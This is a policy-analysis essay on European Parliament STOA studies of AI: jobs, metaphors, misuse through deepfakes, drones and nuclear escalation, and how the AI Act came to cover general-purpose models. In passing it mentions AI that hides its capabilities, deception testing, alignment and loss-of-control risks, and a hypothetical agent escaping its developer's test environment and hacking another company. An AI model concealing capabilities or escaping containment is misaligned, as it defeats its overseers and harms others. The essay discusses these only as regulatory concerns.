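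Pessimists expect the owners of the technology to grow rich while everyone else loses their work and bargaining power. Optimists hope for a "Digital Athens", in which robots take the place of slaves and people devote themselves to friends, art and sport. Boucher points out that both could happen at once in different countries. He does not choose between them, but he calls it reckless to assume, from a few trite observations about the past, that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys.

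His proposals suit a milder future than the one in the title. He suggests more computer science in schools, mid-career retraining, help for new occupations such as digital adviser, and better protection for online platform workers. Retraining helps workers whose jobs change, but it would help little if AI could do nearly every job, including the new ones. The June study has a better answer to that case, with new taxes on the wealth AI generates and perhaps a universal basic income. Neither text considers whether the robots in a Digital Athens would stay obedient. The study presents this vision right after the subsection on runaway AI, but Boucher does not connect the two.

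The second note, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, 2021), appeared a year after the study and developed its advice on language. It argues that the word "intelligence" lets people use "AI" for almost anything "from thermostats to 'terminators'", whether it exists or not. The word also suggests that machines do the same things as people in the same way. People may then trust a program with tasks it cannot do, or blame it when the fault lies with those who used it. They may also see machines as competitors when people and machines could do complementary work.

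Boucher is particularly good on how people use the "terminator", the killer robot of the films, to portray anyone worried about AI as afraid of science fiction. Surveys suggest that most Europeans associate robots with factory machines, and that they broadly support AI but worry about concrete matters such as jobs. The terminator comparison therefore makes it easier to ignore reasonable questions about the AI already in use. It also makes it easier to ignore Häggström's argument, which involves no humanoid robots or hatred of people, but Boucher defends only the concerns about today's applications and doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence in the note.

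He recommends naming the technique and its use, as in "machine learning diagnostic support". For the same reason, he prefers the definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which listed specific techniques, to the Commission's earlier references to "intelligent behaviour". Naming the technique and its use works well for a single-purpose tool but badly for a general-purpose model that can both read scans and write software. The final Act replaced the list of techniques with a broader definition and added rules for general-purpose models.

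The note's criticism of the "global AI race" may matter most for long-term risk, though Boucher does not make the connection. A race implies a single finish line and a single winner, and may push Europe to follow the direction and pace of whoever seems to be ahead. Talk of an arms race can make military AI seem necessary when it is a choice. Brundage had warned in 2018 that developers who feel they are racing may neglect safety, so less competitive language could do some practical good. Boucher had used the metaphor himself in the study, which warns that a race can become a race to the bottom but ends with the message that Europe needs to run its own race. In the note he suggests replacing the metaphor with an "AI Olympics" or with "moonshots" like the Apollo programme, although Apollo was also a race, to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

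## Misuse of AI: weapons, crime and disinformation

Catastrophic misuse differs from the paperclip story in that someone intends the disaster. A machine that follows instructions and has no goals of its own would be enough to cause it. A legislator in 2020 could therefore have taken this risk seriously while sharing all of Boucher's doubts about general AI.

Five STOA studies discuss deliberate harm: two on disinformation (March 2019), one on ethics that includes pages on crime and warfare (March 2020), one on deepfakes (July 2021) and one on future battlefields (August 2021). All five could have drawn on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the subject that came out five weeks before STOA published Brundage's more hopeful essay. The survey sorts the threats into digital ones such as hacking, physical ones such as drone attacks,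 and political ones such as propaganda and surveillance.

Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument is about the labour that attacks require. A fraudster can send one clumsy email to a million people, or research a few victims and write to each of them convincingly. A program that does the research can send a million convincing emails. The paper covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, but the argument also applies to much larger attacks. Mass murder usually takes many helpers, some of whom refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police. AI that did their work would remove these obstacles.

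### Disinformation and deepfakes

The studies of March 2019 presented AI mainly as a remedy for disinformation. Alaphilippe, Gizikis and colleagues (2019), in *Automated tackling of disinformation*, examined emerging threats and what existing countermeasures meant for EU policy, and listed more than 60 European initiatives against disinformation. Marsden and Meyer (2019), in *Regulating disinformation with AI*, weighed technical solutions against freedom of expression and media pluralism.

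A hypothetical example shows why free expression was a concern. Suppose people post a million messages a day on a platform, 10,000 of them contain disinformation, and a filter correctly classifies 95% of both the disinformation and the legitimate messages. It catches 9,500 messages containing disinformation but also flags 49,500 legitimate ones, so more than four in five flagged messages are legitimate. Both the people who spread disinformation and those who run the filter could harm public debate, now or in the near future. That harm is serious but much less severe than mass death.

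STOA's July 2021 study of AI-generated deception, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021), covered fake videos, cloned voices and text that imitates a particular person's style. Many forgers use a pair of programs, one to make fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. Whenever the second program catches a fake, the result is used to improve the first. Better detectors can therefore lead to better forgeries, and van Huijstee and colleagues expected that skilled forgers would still be able to avoid detection.

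The culprits the study describes range from individual blackmailers to foreign intelligence agencies. Most of the harm so far had been to women whose faces people had put into pornographic videos without their consent. Fraudsters had also cloned an executive's voice and used it to persuade an energy firm to send money to a Hungarian bank account.

In 2018, a video of President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared after he had been out of public view for months. A rumour spread that the video was a deepfake meant to hide his poor health, and soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. The rumour could do harm whether or not the video was fake. In experiments that van Huijstee and colleagues cite, people who knew that a political video might be fake began to distrust real videos too. In a similar case in 2021, members of several national parliaments in Europe met a supposed aide to the Russian opposition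 leader Alexei Navalny by video. News reports blamed a deepfake, but the pranksters said they had used a look-alike.

Van Huijstee and colleagues write that, at worst, deepfakes could contribute to violent conflict, a breakdown of government, or a war that starts because a government acts on false information. This comes close to catastrophic misuse, since a breakdown of government could bring down a society. But they give these risks only a few lines and don't explain why a government would go to war over a video without checking it. They are more careful about the economy, and cite the researcher Jon Bateman, who saw no serious threat to global financial stability but thought emerging markets were more exposed. They also cite a study in which political deepfakes deceived people no more often than false text or audio did. On this evidence, deepfakes alone seem unlikely to bring down a stable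 society.

The STOA studies include a forecast that malicious deepfakes would go from unlikely to moderately or highly likely within five years. This was a good forecast. In 2024, for example, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

Van Huijstee and colleagues set out policy options covering the technology, the people who create deepfakes, the platforms that spread them, the victims and the audience. They suggest that the EU could ban some uses, class deepfake technology as high-risk, make platforms run detection software and fund support for victims. They also found it odd that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act treated the software police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk but required only a label on deepfakes themselves. Anonymous blackmailers will not follow the labelling rule. For hostile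 states, they suggest diplomatic action and international agreements not to use deepfakes. The options brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), concentrates on the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, none of which binds a foreign intelligence agency in practice.

The study also describes GPT-3 as a general-purpose language model that performed impressively at translating, answering questions and unscrambling words. Van Huijstee and colleagues treat it as a tool for forging text and pass on its developers' warnings about misinformation and fraud. They do not ask whether a program with such varied skills was a step towards general AI, which was outside their subject. But Boucher, who managed the study, had a year earlier named poor transfer between tasks as one of AI's basic limits.

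### Ordinary crimes with new tools

Most of the crimes in the ethics study are old ones. Bird and colleagues describe gangs that smuggle drugs in unmanned submarines, fraudsters who copy a bank customer's voice from a 20-minute recording, and bots that befriend people online to steal their personal data. They also describe robots that torture prisoners. A robot feels no pity, and whoever sends it feels less responsible for the torture. Some of these threats already existed. American police, for example, had seized remote-controlled submarines carrying cocaine.

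The largest number in these pages is the "millions of people" to whom bots might sell drugs or pornography, which would do a little harm to each of them. The pages on crime include no terrorist attack or other crime that kills many people at once.

Bird and colleagues focus more on who is guilty. A crime normally requires both an act and a guilty mind, and AI can separate the two. A person may intend a crime that a robot carries out, or a program may do something illegal that nobody intended. They report three approaches from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. The law can treat the AI like a child whom an adult has told to steal, and punish whoever gave the instruction. It can punish programmers who knew that a crime was a natural or probable consequence of their work, for instance when a factory robot mistakes a worker for a threat and injures him. Or it can hold the AI itself liable, as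 with a driverless car that speeds, though it is unclear what punishing a car would mean.

The scholar Williams warned that if guilt depends on knowledge, the people who build and use an AI system are legally safer when they know less about what it does. Strict criminal liability would remove this incentive to stay ignorant by punishing them regardless of what they knew. But Williams still thought the law should not drop the requirement of a guilty mind just because it is hard to prove. The incentive would matter even more with very dangerous systems, because a company could protect itself by not looking for ways its product could be misused.

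Criminal penalties may deter a fraudster, but they do little to deter an attacker who expects to die or a government that no court can reach. Stopping these attackers requires controls on dangerous tools and materials before an attack, and the pages on crime do not cover such controls.

### A hundred thousand drones

The case study on warfare comes closest to discussing catastrophic misuse. Bird and colleagues rely heavily on a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan; Allen was also a co-author with Brundage and colleagues. Allen and Chan thought that AI might change warfare as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, or more. They were comparing importance, and the case study does not discuss combining AI with nuclear or biological weapons.

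A modern military aircraft can cost more than $100 million and a good quadcopter drone about $1,000. Bird and colleagues conclude from these prices that an air force could buy a million drones for the price of one aircraft, but the correct figure is 100,000. They add that commercial drones had a short range at the time but might one day fly as far as ballistic missiles.

An attack with 100,000 piloted drones would need 100,000 pilots, but a small group could launch the same number of drones if they found and attacked targets by themselves. If only one in ten killed somebody, 10,000 people would die. Explosives, batteries, transport and electronic jamming would all make such an attack harder than this arithmetic suggests. Still, a cheap weapon could become a weapon of mass destruction in this way without any general AI.

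Bird and colleagues give most of the premises of this argument but never combine them. They mention the low price, the growing autonomy and the likelihood that some states and armed groups will show less restraint than the US Department of Defense, which had restricted autonomous weapons. Their examples are a robot sniper that kills one person from a distance and a self-driving car bomb that needs no suicidal driver. The larger danger was not new to STOA, since Häggström had quoted a warning about terrorists and warlords in 2018.

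Nearly half of the case study is about whether autonomous weapons are lawful and moral. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Many researchers doubted that a machine could make these judgements. Lim replied that future machines might make them well enough. Peter Asaro thought this was irrelevant, because only a human should ever decide to kill. Lim also doubted that being killed by a robot is less dignified than being killed by a cruise missile, since the victim is unlikely to care who or what released the weapon.

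These are good questions for an army that wants to obey the law, and Asaro's principle would be a reasonable basis for a treaty. The questions matter less for catastrophic misuse, because somebody planning a massacre does not need a weapon that can spare civilians. The practical questions then are who can buy the drones, explosives and software, and how a city could defend itself.

Bird and colleagues report a Russian plan for remote-controlled and autonomous machines to provide 30% of the country's combat power by 2030. They expect other countries to set similar goals, which would lead to an arms race. They also write that AI could affect global stability by making countries more willing to go to war, but they do not explain how. One plausible reason is that leaders find it easier to start a war when fewer of their own soldiers will die.

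The case study makes no recommendations, and the options brief leaves the subject out. Autonomous weapons were the deadliest misuse of AI that STOA's writers discussed regularly, and Boucher had already called them a possible red line. Yet Metzinger's 2018 proposal to ban offensive autonomous weapons research in the EU was more specific than anything Bird and colleagues proposed on the subject.

### The battlefield of 2040

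In August 2021 STOA published a study that looked about twenty years ahead. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American think tank RAND, wrote it at the request of the subcommittee on security and defence. Pataki (2021) summarised it for the Scientific Foresight Unit in *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*.

The new study's long horizon matters because STOA's writers had treated general AI as too remote for detailed study. Respondents to the survey in Boucher's footnote had given an even chance of human-level AI by about 2045, only five years after the date in the new study's title. Armed forces normally plan that far ahead because they keep ships and aircraft for decades and must guess what these will face. The panel could evidently commission work on uncertain technology two decades away when a committee wanted it.

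RAND Europe examined six groups of technology: AI and big data, robotics and autonomous systems, biotechnology, weapons with novel effects, space technology, and links between humans and machines. Pataki reports that technology alone was unlikely to transform the battlefield. Armies would also have to change their organisation and culture, and war would stay unpredictable. He also expects new technology to blur the line between open war and hostile acts short of it, such as sabotage and disinformation.

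His account is mainly about European armed forces and their adversaries. He stresses the danger that European forces will fall behind, for example because their equipment becomes obsolete or because much of the new technology comes from private companies outside the traditional defence industry. The policy options address this danger and would not limit what anyone may build. The EU and its members should invest in a broad range of military capabilities, make their institutions quicker to adopt new technology, and work more closely with industry on research.

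Pataki does not mention general AI or estimate deaths. He lists autonomous systems as a technology to watch but does not discuss who should decide to kill or how a conflict might escalate. The findings that the Scientific Foresight Unit chose to present to the public in this one-page summary did not include loss of control or nuclear war, though RAND Europe may still have examined these subjects.

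RAND's American researchers had already written about escalation in a 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, which also looked ahead to 2040. Browne, in *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, reported their concern that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side expecting the other to survive an attack and strike back. If AI helped one country find another's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. According to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, the researchers thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic risks.

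This is a better example of a catastrophic risk from military AI than a swarm of drones, because the weapons that could kill millions already exist. It is not quite misuse as Brundage and colleagues understood it, since it could happen without either government wanting a nuclear war. But it requires no general AI, and it would have fitted the 2021 study well. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned in its assessment of the battlefield of 2040 that the spread of new weapons systems would heighten the risk of escalation and could make combat deadlier.

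There is a case for leaving general AI out of a defence study. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a later study for the British government, observes that discussions of military AI often prioritise high-profile issues such as autonomous weapons and general AI. Planners responsible for buying radios and training soldiers may reasonably want a study to cover other topics.

However, the finding that technology alone rarely transforms war applies less to general AI than to most inventions. Armies are slow to adopt new machines partly because people have to work out how to use them, and a general AI could do some of that work itself. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in another RAND report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, considered it plausible that AI would match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. This falls within the period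 RAND Europe studied for the Parliament in 2021. The Parliament's own researchers had also become less cautious in their claims about military AI. In a briefing on defence, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) wrote that AI might transform warfare as gunpowder and nuclear weapons had.

### Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attack

Bird and colleagues' pages on crime and war, van Huijstee and colleagues' account of the risks, and Pataki's summary do not describe anyone using AI to design a disease, make a chemical weapon, launch a nuclear weapon, or shut down a country's power supply or hospitals. The closest cases they describe are programs that fool a bank's identity checks and con artists who trick employees into revealing passwords. Kritikos had briefly mentioned cyber-attacks in 2019, as had Koene and colleagues.

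STOA covered political threats well compared with Brundage and colleagues. Its two disinformation studies and its long study of deepfakes go into more detail than a general survey could. It covered physical threats reasonably well but made no useful proposals. The clearest gap is digital threats, which were one of Brundage and colleagues' three main categories but received no comparable treatment in these STOA studies. Brundage and colleagues also advised AI researchers to consider how others might misuse their work, and to learn from computer security, where experts look for weaknesses before attackers find them. STOA's policy options on deepfakes are partly in line with this advice, but they apply to only one kind of misuse.

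It is harder to fault the STOA studies for missing biological and chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues had no separate category for these either, and one of the best-known demonstrations of the risk came only in March 2022. Researchers at an American drug company reported that they had changed the settings of a program for finding medicines so that it looked for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and doing so would have been a separate and difficult task.

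The battlefield study offered the best opportunity to raise the subject in 2021. RAND Europe had chosen AI and biotechnology as two of the study's six technology groups, and Pataki wrote that nobody could fully understand the effects of new technologies without considering how they interact. He gave no example of how AI and biotechnology might interact.

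## The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and its advisory board

The studies of 2019 to 2021 came from separate projects with different authors, and nobody had the job of following up on the 2018 essays. STOA did create two bodies that could have done so. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) brought the panel's AI work together under one name, and the International Advisory Board (INAB) gave the panel outside experts to consult.

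### A centre inside the panel

The panel decided to establish the centre on 19 December 2019. *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) dates the centre to early 2020, probably because STOA's chair, Eva Kaili, announced it publicly at a workshop on 29 January.

STOA said the centre would produce studies, hold public events and give people inside and outside the Parliament a place to exchange information. It would also provide expertise on what AI can and cannot do, and on its ethical, legal, economic and social implications. According to *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020), Kaili expected the centre to promote "reflection on the future development of AI". General AI would have fitted easily into this broad remit.

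In practice the centre was mostly a name for work that STOA was already doing. In its report on 2021, STOA lists separate staff for the European Science-Media Hub, its service for journalists, but none for the centre. It refers readers to the chapter on STOA's own projects for the centre's events and publications that year. The panel had up to €650,000 to spend on all its subjects in 2021 and committed €428,120. That left about a third, so the panel could probably have afforded a study of general AI, though the staff may not have had time to manage one.

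The centre's main addition was a web page with a glossary of key terms, an overview of the Parliament's resolutions and other EU policy documents on AI, and a repository of links to publications. The centre also helped members follow the AI Act and several related laws on data, cybersecurity and online platforms. This work was useful because a member's assistant with little time to prepare for a vote needs a reliable list more than another study.

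The repository includes material from other parts of the Parliament's research service, some of it older than the centre, so the 2018 collection and the workshop with Pinker were still listed in February 2022. Because the list gives only titles, a reader could not tell that the collection was the place to learn about alignment. The newer entries reflected current events. Four of the nine "What if...?" notes on AI from 2020 are about the pandemic, which began within weeks of the centre's creation.

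### The workshop and the podcasts

The workshop where Kaili announced the centre was STOA's first event of the new parliamentary term, and the room was full. *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020) describes a discussion about trust, data and fundamental rights. The main speaker was Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, who was about to publish a white paper on AI. She wanted a cautious approach to high-risk uses, especially in healthcare and transport. Members asked her about privacy, data ownership, skills and cybersecurity.

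Andrea Renda, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, called AI a "beast we need to tame", but he was arguing for flexible, risk-based rules, not warning of a machine that escapes. Anthony Gooch, of the OECD, said that what matters is how people use the technology, not the technology itself. The Commission's draft law later rested on much the same idea. In Kritikos's account, nobody raised general AI, loss of control or extinction.

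In September 2020 the panel agreed to partner with the OECD's Global Parliamentary Network, which brings together legislators from 42 countries. That December, 120 parliamentarians attended the launch meeting and discussed the pandemic, liability and the lack of medical data about women. The partners then made seven podcasts. Boucher (2021) describes them in *New STOA series of podcasts on artificial intelligence*, and Lekaviciute also describes them.

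| Year | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | International cooperation | Eva Kaili, Anthony Gooch, Jeremias Prassl, Kate Crawford |
| 2021 | Innovation, regulation and citizens | Lina Gálvez, Deirdre Clune, Andrea Renda |
| 2021 | Putting ethical principles into practice | Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, Lorena Jaume-Palasí |
| 2022 | Healthcare | Lina Gálvez, Karim Lekadir |
| 2022 | Public and private uses under the AI Act | Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, Ilina Georgieva |
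| 2022 | Data governance | Pernille Weiss, Linnet Taylor |
| 2022 | Risks to democracy | Eva Kaili, Anthony Gooch |

Neither description mentions general AI, alignment or existential risk. Both are short, and Boucher or Lekaviciute may have left out a speaker's remark about one of these subjects, but nobody chose any of them as a topic. The 2022 series came out in October, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

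The repository also lists a discussion that looked further ahead, a roundtable the European Parliamentary Research Service held in September 2021 on how AI will change humanity. *All-encompassing transformation, creative AI and superhumans* (Papunen, 2021) summarises it. Vladimír Šucha of UNESCO talked about brain-computer interfaces, digital immortality and "superhumans" with abilities other people can't reach. These are changes to people, and he does not seem to have considered a machine with such abilities. Renda said everyone should discuss AI together before the utopia turned into a "dystopia where AI will kill us". Papunen doesn't report how he thought that might happen.

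Laura Nurski, of the think tank Bruegel, came closer to the argument in Häggström's essay. She pointed out that humans decide what an algorithm optimises, so they should choose good targets. This is the lesson of the paperclip story, but she applied it to algorithms that neglect the environment or people's wellbeing. She also warned that people who hand over too many decisions may lose the ability to make them.

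### Thirty-one advisers

On 10 July 2020 the panel decided to appoint the advisory board, and that October it agreed on whom to invite. According to STOA, the board had 31 members from universities, international organisations, companies, civil society and think tanks, and was to focus on AI. Kaili chaired the board. It met online for the first time on 5 February 2021, mainly so that members could get to know one another and the panel.

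STOA's annual report does not list the board's members. It mentions one of them, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, because she appeared in a podcast. Renda is another, according to a biography on AI World. The Portuguese research institute INESC-ID announced a third in *Arlindo Oliveira is one of the new members of STOA International Advisory*. Jaume-Palasí works on the ethics of automated systems, and Renda on regulation. Oliveira, a computer scientist, comes closest to the long-term questions, since his 2017 book *The Digital Mind* discusses whether machines could have minds. None of the three is known mainly for work on existential risk.

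Three names out of 31 are too few to show that nobody on the board worked on the subject. One of the other 28 may well have done so, but STOA published a detailed summary of only one discussion, and it shows no sign of that person's influence.

The board only advised STOA, which itself only advises the Parliament, but Oliveira had high hopes for the appointment. He said the panel would define and propose the policies that Europe would adopt for key digital technologies.

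### The meeting of 24 June 2021

The board's second meeting was about the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, set requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and policing, imposed transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and left most of the rest to voluntary codes.

In *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Boucher and Pierer (2021) report that the participants welcomed the proposal but had many doubts about the details. Some feared that national authorities would enforce it unevenly and suggested a group of experts to help with difficult technical questions. Others saw a conflict of interest in letting companies assess their own compliance and wanted independent auditors. Several thought the draft should distinguish more clearly between a system's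 developers and its users.

Participants also questioned how the draft measured risk, since many low-risk uses, such as targeted content, might together do as much harm as a high-risk one. The ban on manipulation covered only intentional manipulation, so it would not have covered a program that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Participants raised this as a consumer protection issue, though it also applies to any capable system with a badly chosen goal.

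The draft relied on two lists, one of techniques that counted as AI (Annex I) and one of high-risk uses (Annex III). The Commission could update both, but several participants expected it always to lag behind developments and preferred general criteria. One participant also suggested that by focusing on specific applications, the draft could miss an opportunity to address general-purpose AI, which might become increasingly important.

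Boucher and Pierer give this suggestion one sentence near the end of a long paragraph, without saying who made it or how many people agreed. The suggestion was an excellent forecast and probably the most far-sighted remark in their summary.

### The trouble with a list of uses

Suppose a company sells a language model that can answer questions, summarise documents and write software. A bakery uses it to write recipes. A small software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Ranking job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses.

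Under the 2021 draft, the strictest duties depended on a system's intended purpose. If the developer said only that its model processes text, the model had no high-risk purpose, and those duties fell on the small firm using the model instead of the developer. The firm was responsible for the accuracy of the results and the quality of the training data, which it had never seen. If the model ranks women lower because of the text it learned from, the developer is in the best position to correct this, and the same fault may appear in every other customer's product.

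Lawmakers could instead treat the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for recruitment, but somebody might also use it for policing, education, credit scoring and almost everything else on the list. The developer would have to prepare for all of these uses, and the bakery would help to pay for that preparation.

Adding uses to the list helps when a new use appears, but it does not solve the problem that nobody can say in advance what a general-purpose model is for. Some dangers also come from what a model can do, whoever has it. A criminal who uses one to break into a hospital's computers will ignore any requirement to carry out a conformity assessment. The law therefore needs some duties that apply to the model and its developer before anyone has chosen a use.

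This argument does not depend on general AI. It applies even to a mediocre model that people use for many things, so Bentley could have accepted the suggestion in full and still regarded superintelligence as science fiction.

A law on general-purpose AI could give regulators some authority over general AI, since a general AI offered for sale would almost certainly be a general-purpose system. Whether this authority would help depends on the duties the law imposes. A duty to tell customers about a model's limitations would solve much of the small firm's problem, but it would do nothing about a machine that hides what it can do.

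### General-purpose AI enters the Act

The member states' governments took up the subject in the Council in November 2021. Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, proposed that general-purpose systems should not automatically fall under the Act, and that whoever gave one a high-risk purpose should carry the duties. This would have protected the developers. France, which took over the chair in 2022, moved the text away from protecting them. The Council's position of December 2022 applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, and left the details for later.

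OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. Within months, ordinary voters were using a general-purpose model, which made the gap in the draft hard to overlook. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own position, which included duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn because they feared the rules would harm European developers. The negotiators reached a compromise in December.

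STOA claims some credit for the Parliament's part in this. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term* describes the panel's work as having contributed to the discussions that prepared the Act. That is plausible for the work as a whole, but there is no good evidence that the board's suggestion led to the rules on general-purpose AI. Others were making the same argument at the time, including the Future of Life Institute, which urged the EU in August 2021 to cover general-purpose systems.

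The final Act kept the approach based on uses. Eunews (2024) lists bans on social scoring by governments and on emotion recognition at work, and a requirement to register high-risk systems in an EU database. The negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document each model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models have some exemptions. These rules deal with much of the small firm's problem.

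The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

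The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would exceed it, at 3.6 × 10^25. The threshold is a crude measure of danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing, so the Commission can also designate models below it.

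Readers of STOA's studies may be most surprised by recital 110 of the Act, which lists risks identified in international discussions. They include chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". This is alignment in Häggström's technical sense. Recitals only help to interpret a law, but the code of practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, turned the concern into detailed commitments. Its chapter on safety and security makes loss of control one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

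### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, is responsible for this work.

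The office also has outside experts. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) asked for expertise on general-purpose AI. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 in June 2026, along with an Advisory Forum of 174 members from universities, civil society and industry. The Commission says the panel's main tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to classify and evaluate models. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model, which gives the panel more direct influence than STOA's board ever had.

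The panel's membership also differs from what is known of the board's. The University of Cambridge names several panel members with links to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and wrote the 2018 report on malicious use with Brundage and others. Another, Charlotte Stix, has worked on AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. By 2026, the EU had formally appointed advisers who worked on the subjects in Häggström's essay, but they advised the Commission and national authorities.

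The Act may still leave a gap before a model's release, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product goes on the market. If that exemption covered a case in which an AI agent escaped its developer's test environment and hacked another company's systems, the Act would have the same weakness as the regulator that Koene and colleagues proposed in 2019, which would have had no authority over how a company built and tested its systems.

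### After 2022

STOA does not appear to have announced an end to either body, but the panel had appointed the board only for the rest of the parliamentary term that ended in 2024. Kaili chaired the board as the vice-president responsible for STOA until December 2022, when the Parliament removed her from that office after Belgian police arrested her in a corruption investigation. She denied the allegations. She had been the most prominent supporter of both bodies, but it is unclear whether her departure affected the board's work.

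The centre's name seems to have fallen out of use while its work continued. The Science-Media Hub's June 2024 review of the term mentions neither the centre nor the board. STOA's *AI-related activities*, a web page from after the Act came into force, does not mention them either, although it repeats the centre's old statement of purpose almost word for word.

EPTA's *European Parliament* still describes the centre's work in the present tense, and OECD's *Marcus Scheuren*, a biography of the official who took over the Scientific Foresight Unit in 2022, lists the "Centre4AI" among the bodies the unit hosts. The centre may still exist formally. STOA kept working on AI under new leadership. At an event on AI in science, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) summarised that May, speakers discussed competitiveness, the links between AI and psychology, and how researchers use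 and abuse the technology.

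## How often general AI appeared, and explanations for the pattern

The repository kept by STOA's AI centre allows a rough count. Its February 2022 edition lists 29 STOA publications dated from March 2019 to December 2021: 16 studies, three briefings and ten "What if...?" notes. The list is slightly incomplete, as it omits a December 2020 study on digital surveillance and the future of work, which the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) cites as the Scientific Foresight Unit's work.

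The table covers these 29 publications and two studies from later in 2022. "Chapter" means a chapter or something of similar substance. The repository gives titles and dates but no authors, so a dash marks publications whose authorship it doesn't make clear. "Unclassified" means that a judgement would rest on a title or short summary alone. None of those titles and summaries refers to general AI, but the full texts could mention it.

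| Date | Subject | Type | Written by | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | How AI works | Briefing | Staff | Chapter |
| March 2019 | Why AI matters | Briefing | Staff | Chapter |
| March 2019 | Law and ethics | Briefing | Staff | Nothing |
| March 2019 | Algorithmic decisions | Study | Contractors | Unclassified |
| March 2019 | Countering disinformation | Study | Contractors | Unclassified |
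| March 2019 | Regulating disinformation | Study | Contractors | Unclassified |
| April 2019 | Algorithmic accountability | Study | Contractors | Nothing |
| March 2020 | Ethics of AI | Study | Contractors | Chapter |
| March 2020 | The end of work | Note | Staff | Passing mention |
| June 2020 | AI in general | Study | Staff | Chapter |
| June 2020 | Data protection | Study | Contractors | Unclassified |
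| June 2021 | Metaphors for AI | Note | Staff | Nothing |
| July 2021 | Deepfakes | Study | Contractors | Nothing |
| August 2021 | The battlefield of 2040 | Study | Contractors | Unclassified |
| 2019–2021 | Political campaigns, ethics policy, automation at work, education, health data, biometrics, key technologies | Seven studies | – | Unclassified |
| 2020 | Covid-19 (four notes), dementia, the environment, traffic, blockchain | Eight notes | – | Unclassified |
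| 2022 | Auditing datasets, healthcare | Two studies | – | Unclassified |

Of the nine classified publications, four treat general AI at length, one mentions it in passing and four leave it out. Boucher wrote three of the four long treatments. Bird and colleagues wrote the other, but its material on superintelligence is scattered over several short passages, so the term "chapter" fits it only loosely. Boucher's note on work is also only loosely a passing mention, because it imagines machines that do jobs at least as well as people but is about employment.

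Only four of the 29 publications cover general AI at length, but most of the 29 deal with a single application and have no need to discuss superintelligence, as with the two-page paper on thermal cameras. Six of the nine classified publications are about AI as a whole, and those six include all four that cover general AI at length. STOA therefore usually included the subject when it published on AI as a whole. It rarely did so after June 2020. Judging by the titles, only one of the 14 later publications, a two-page note on metaphors, is about AI as a whole.

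Two things need explaining: why STOA's work became narrower after the middle of 2020, and why the panel never ordered a study of general AI itself.

### The Parliament's own texts

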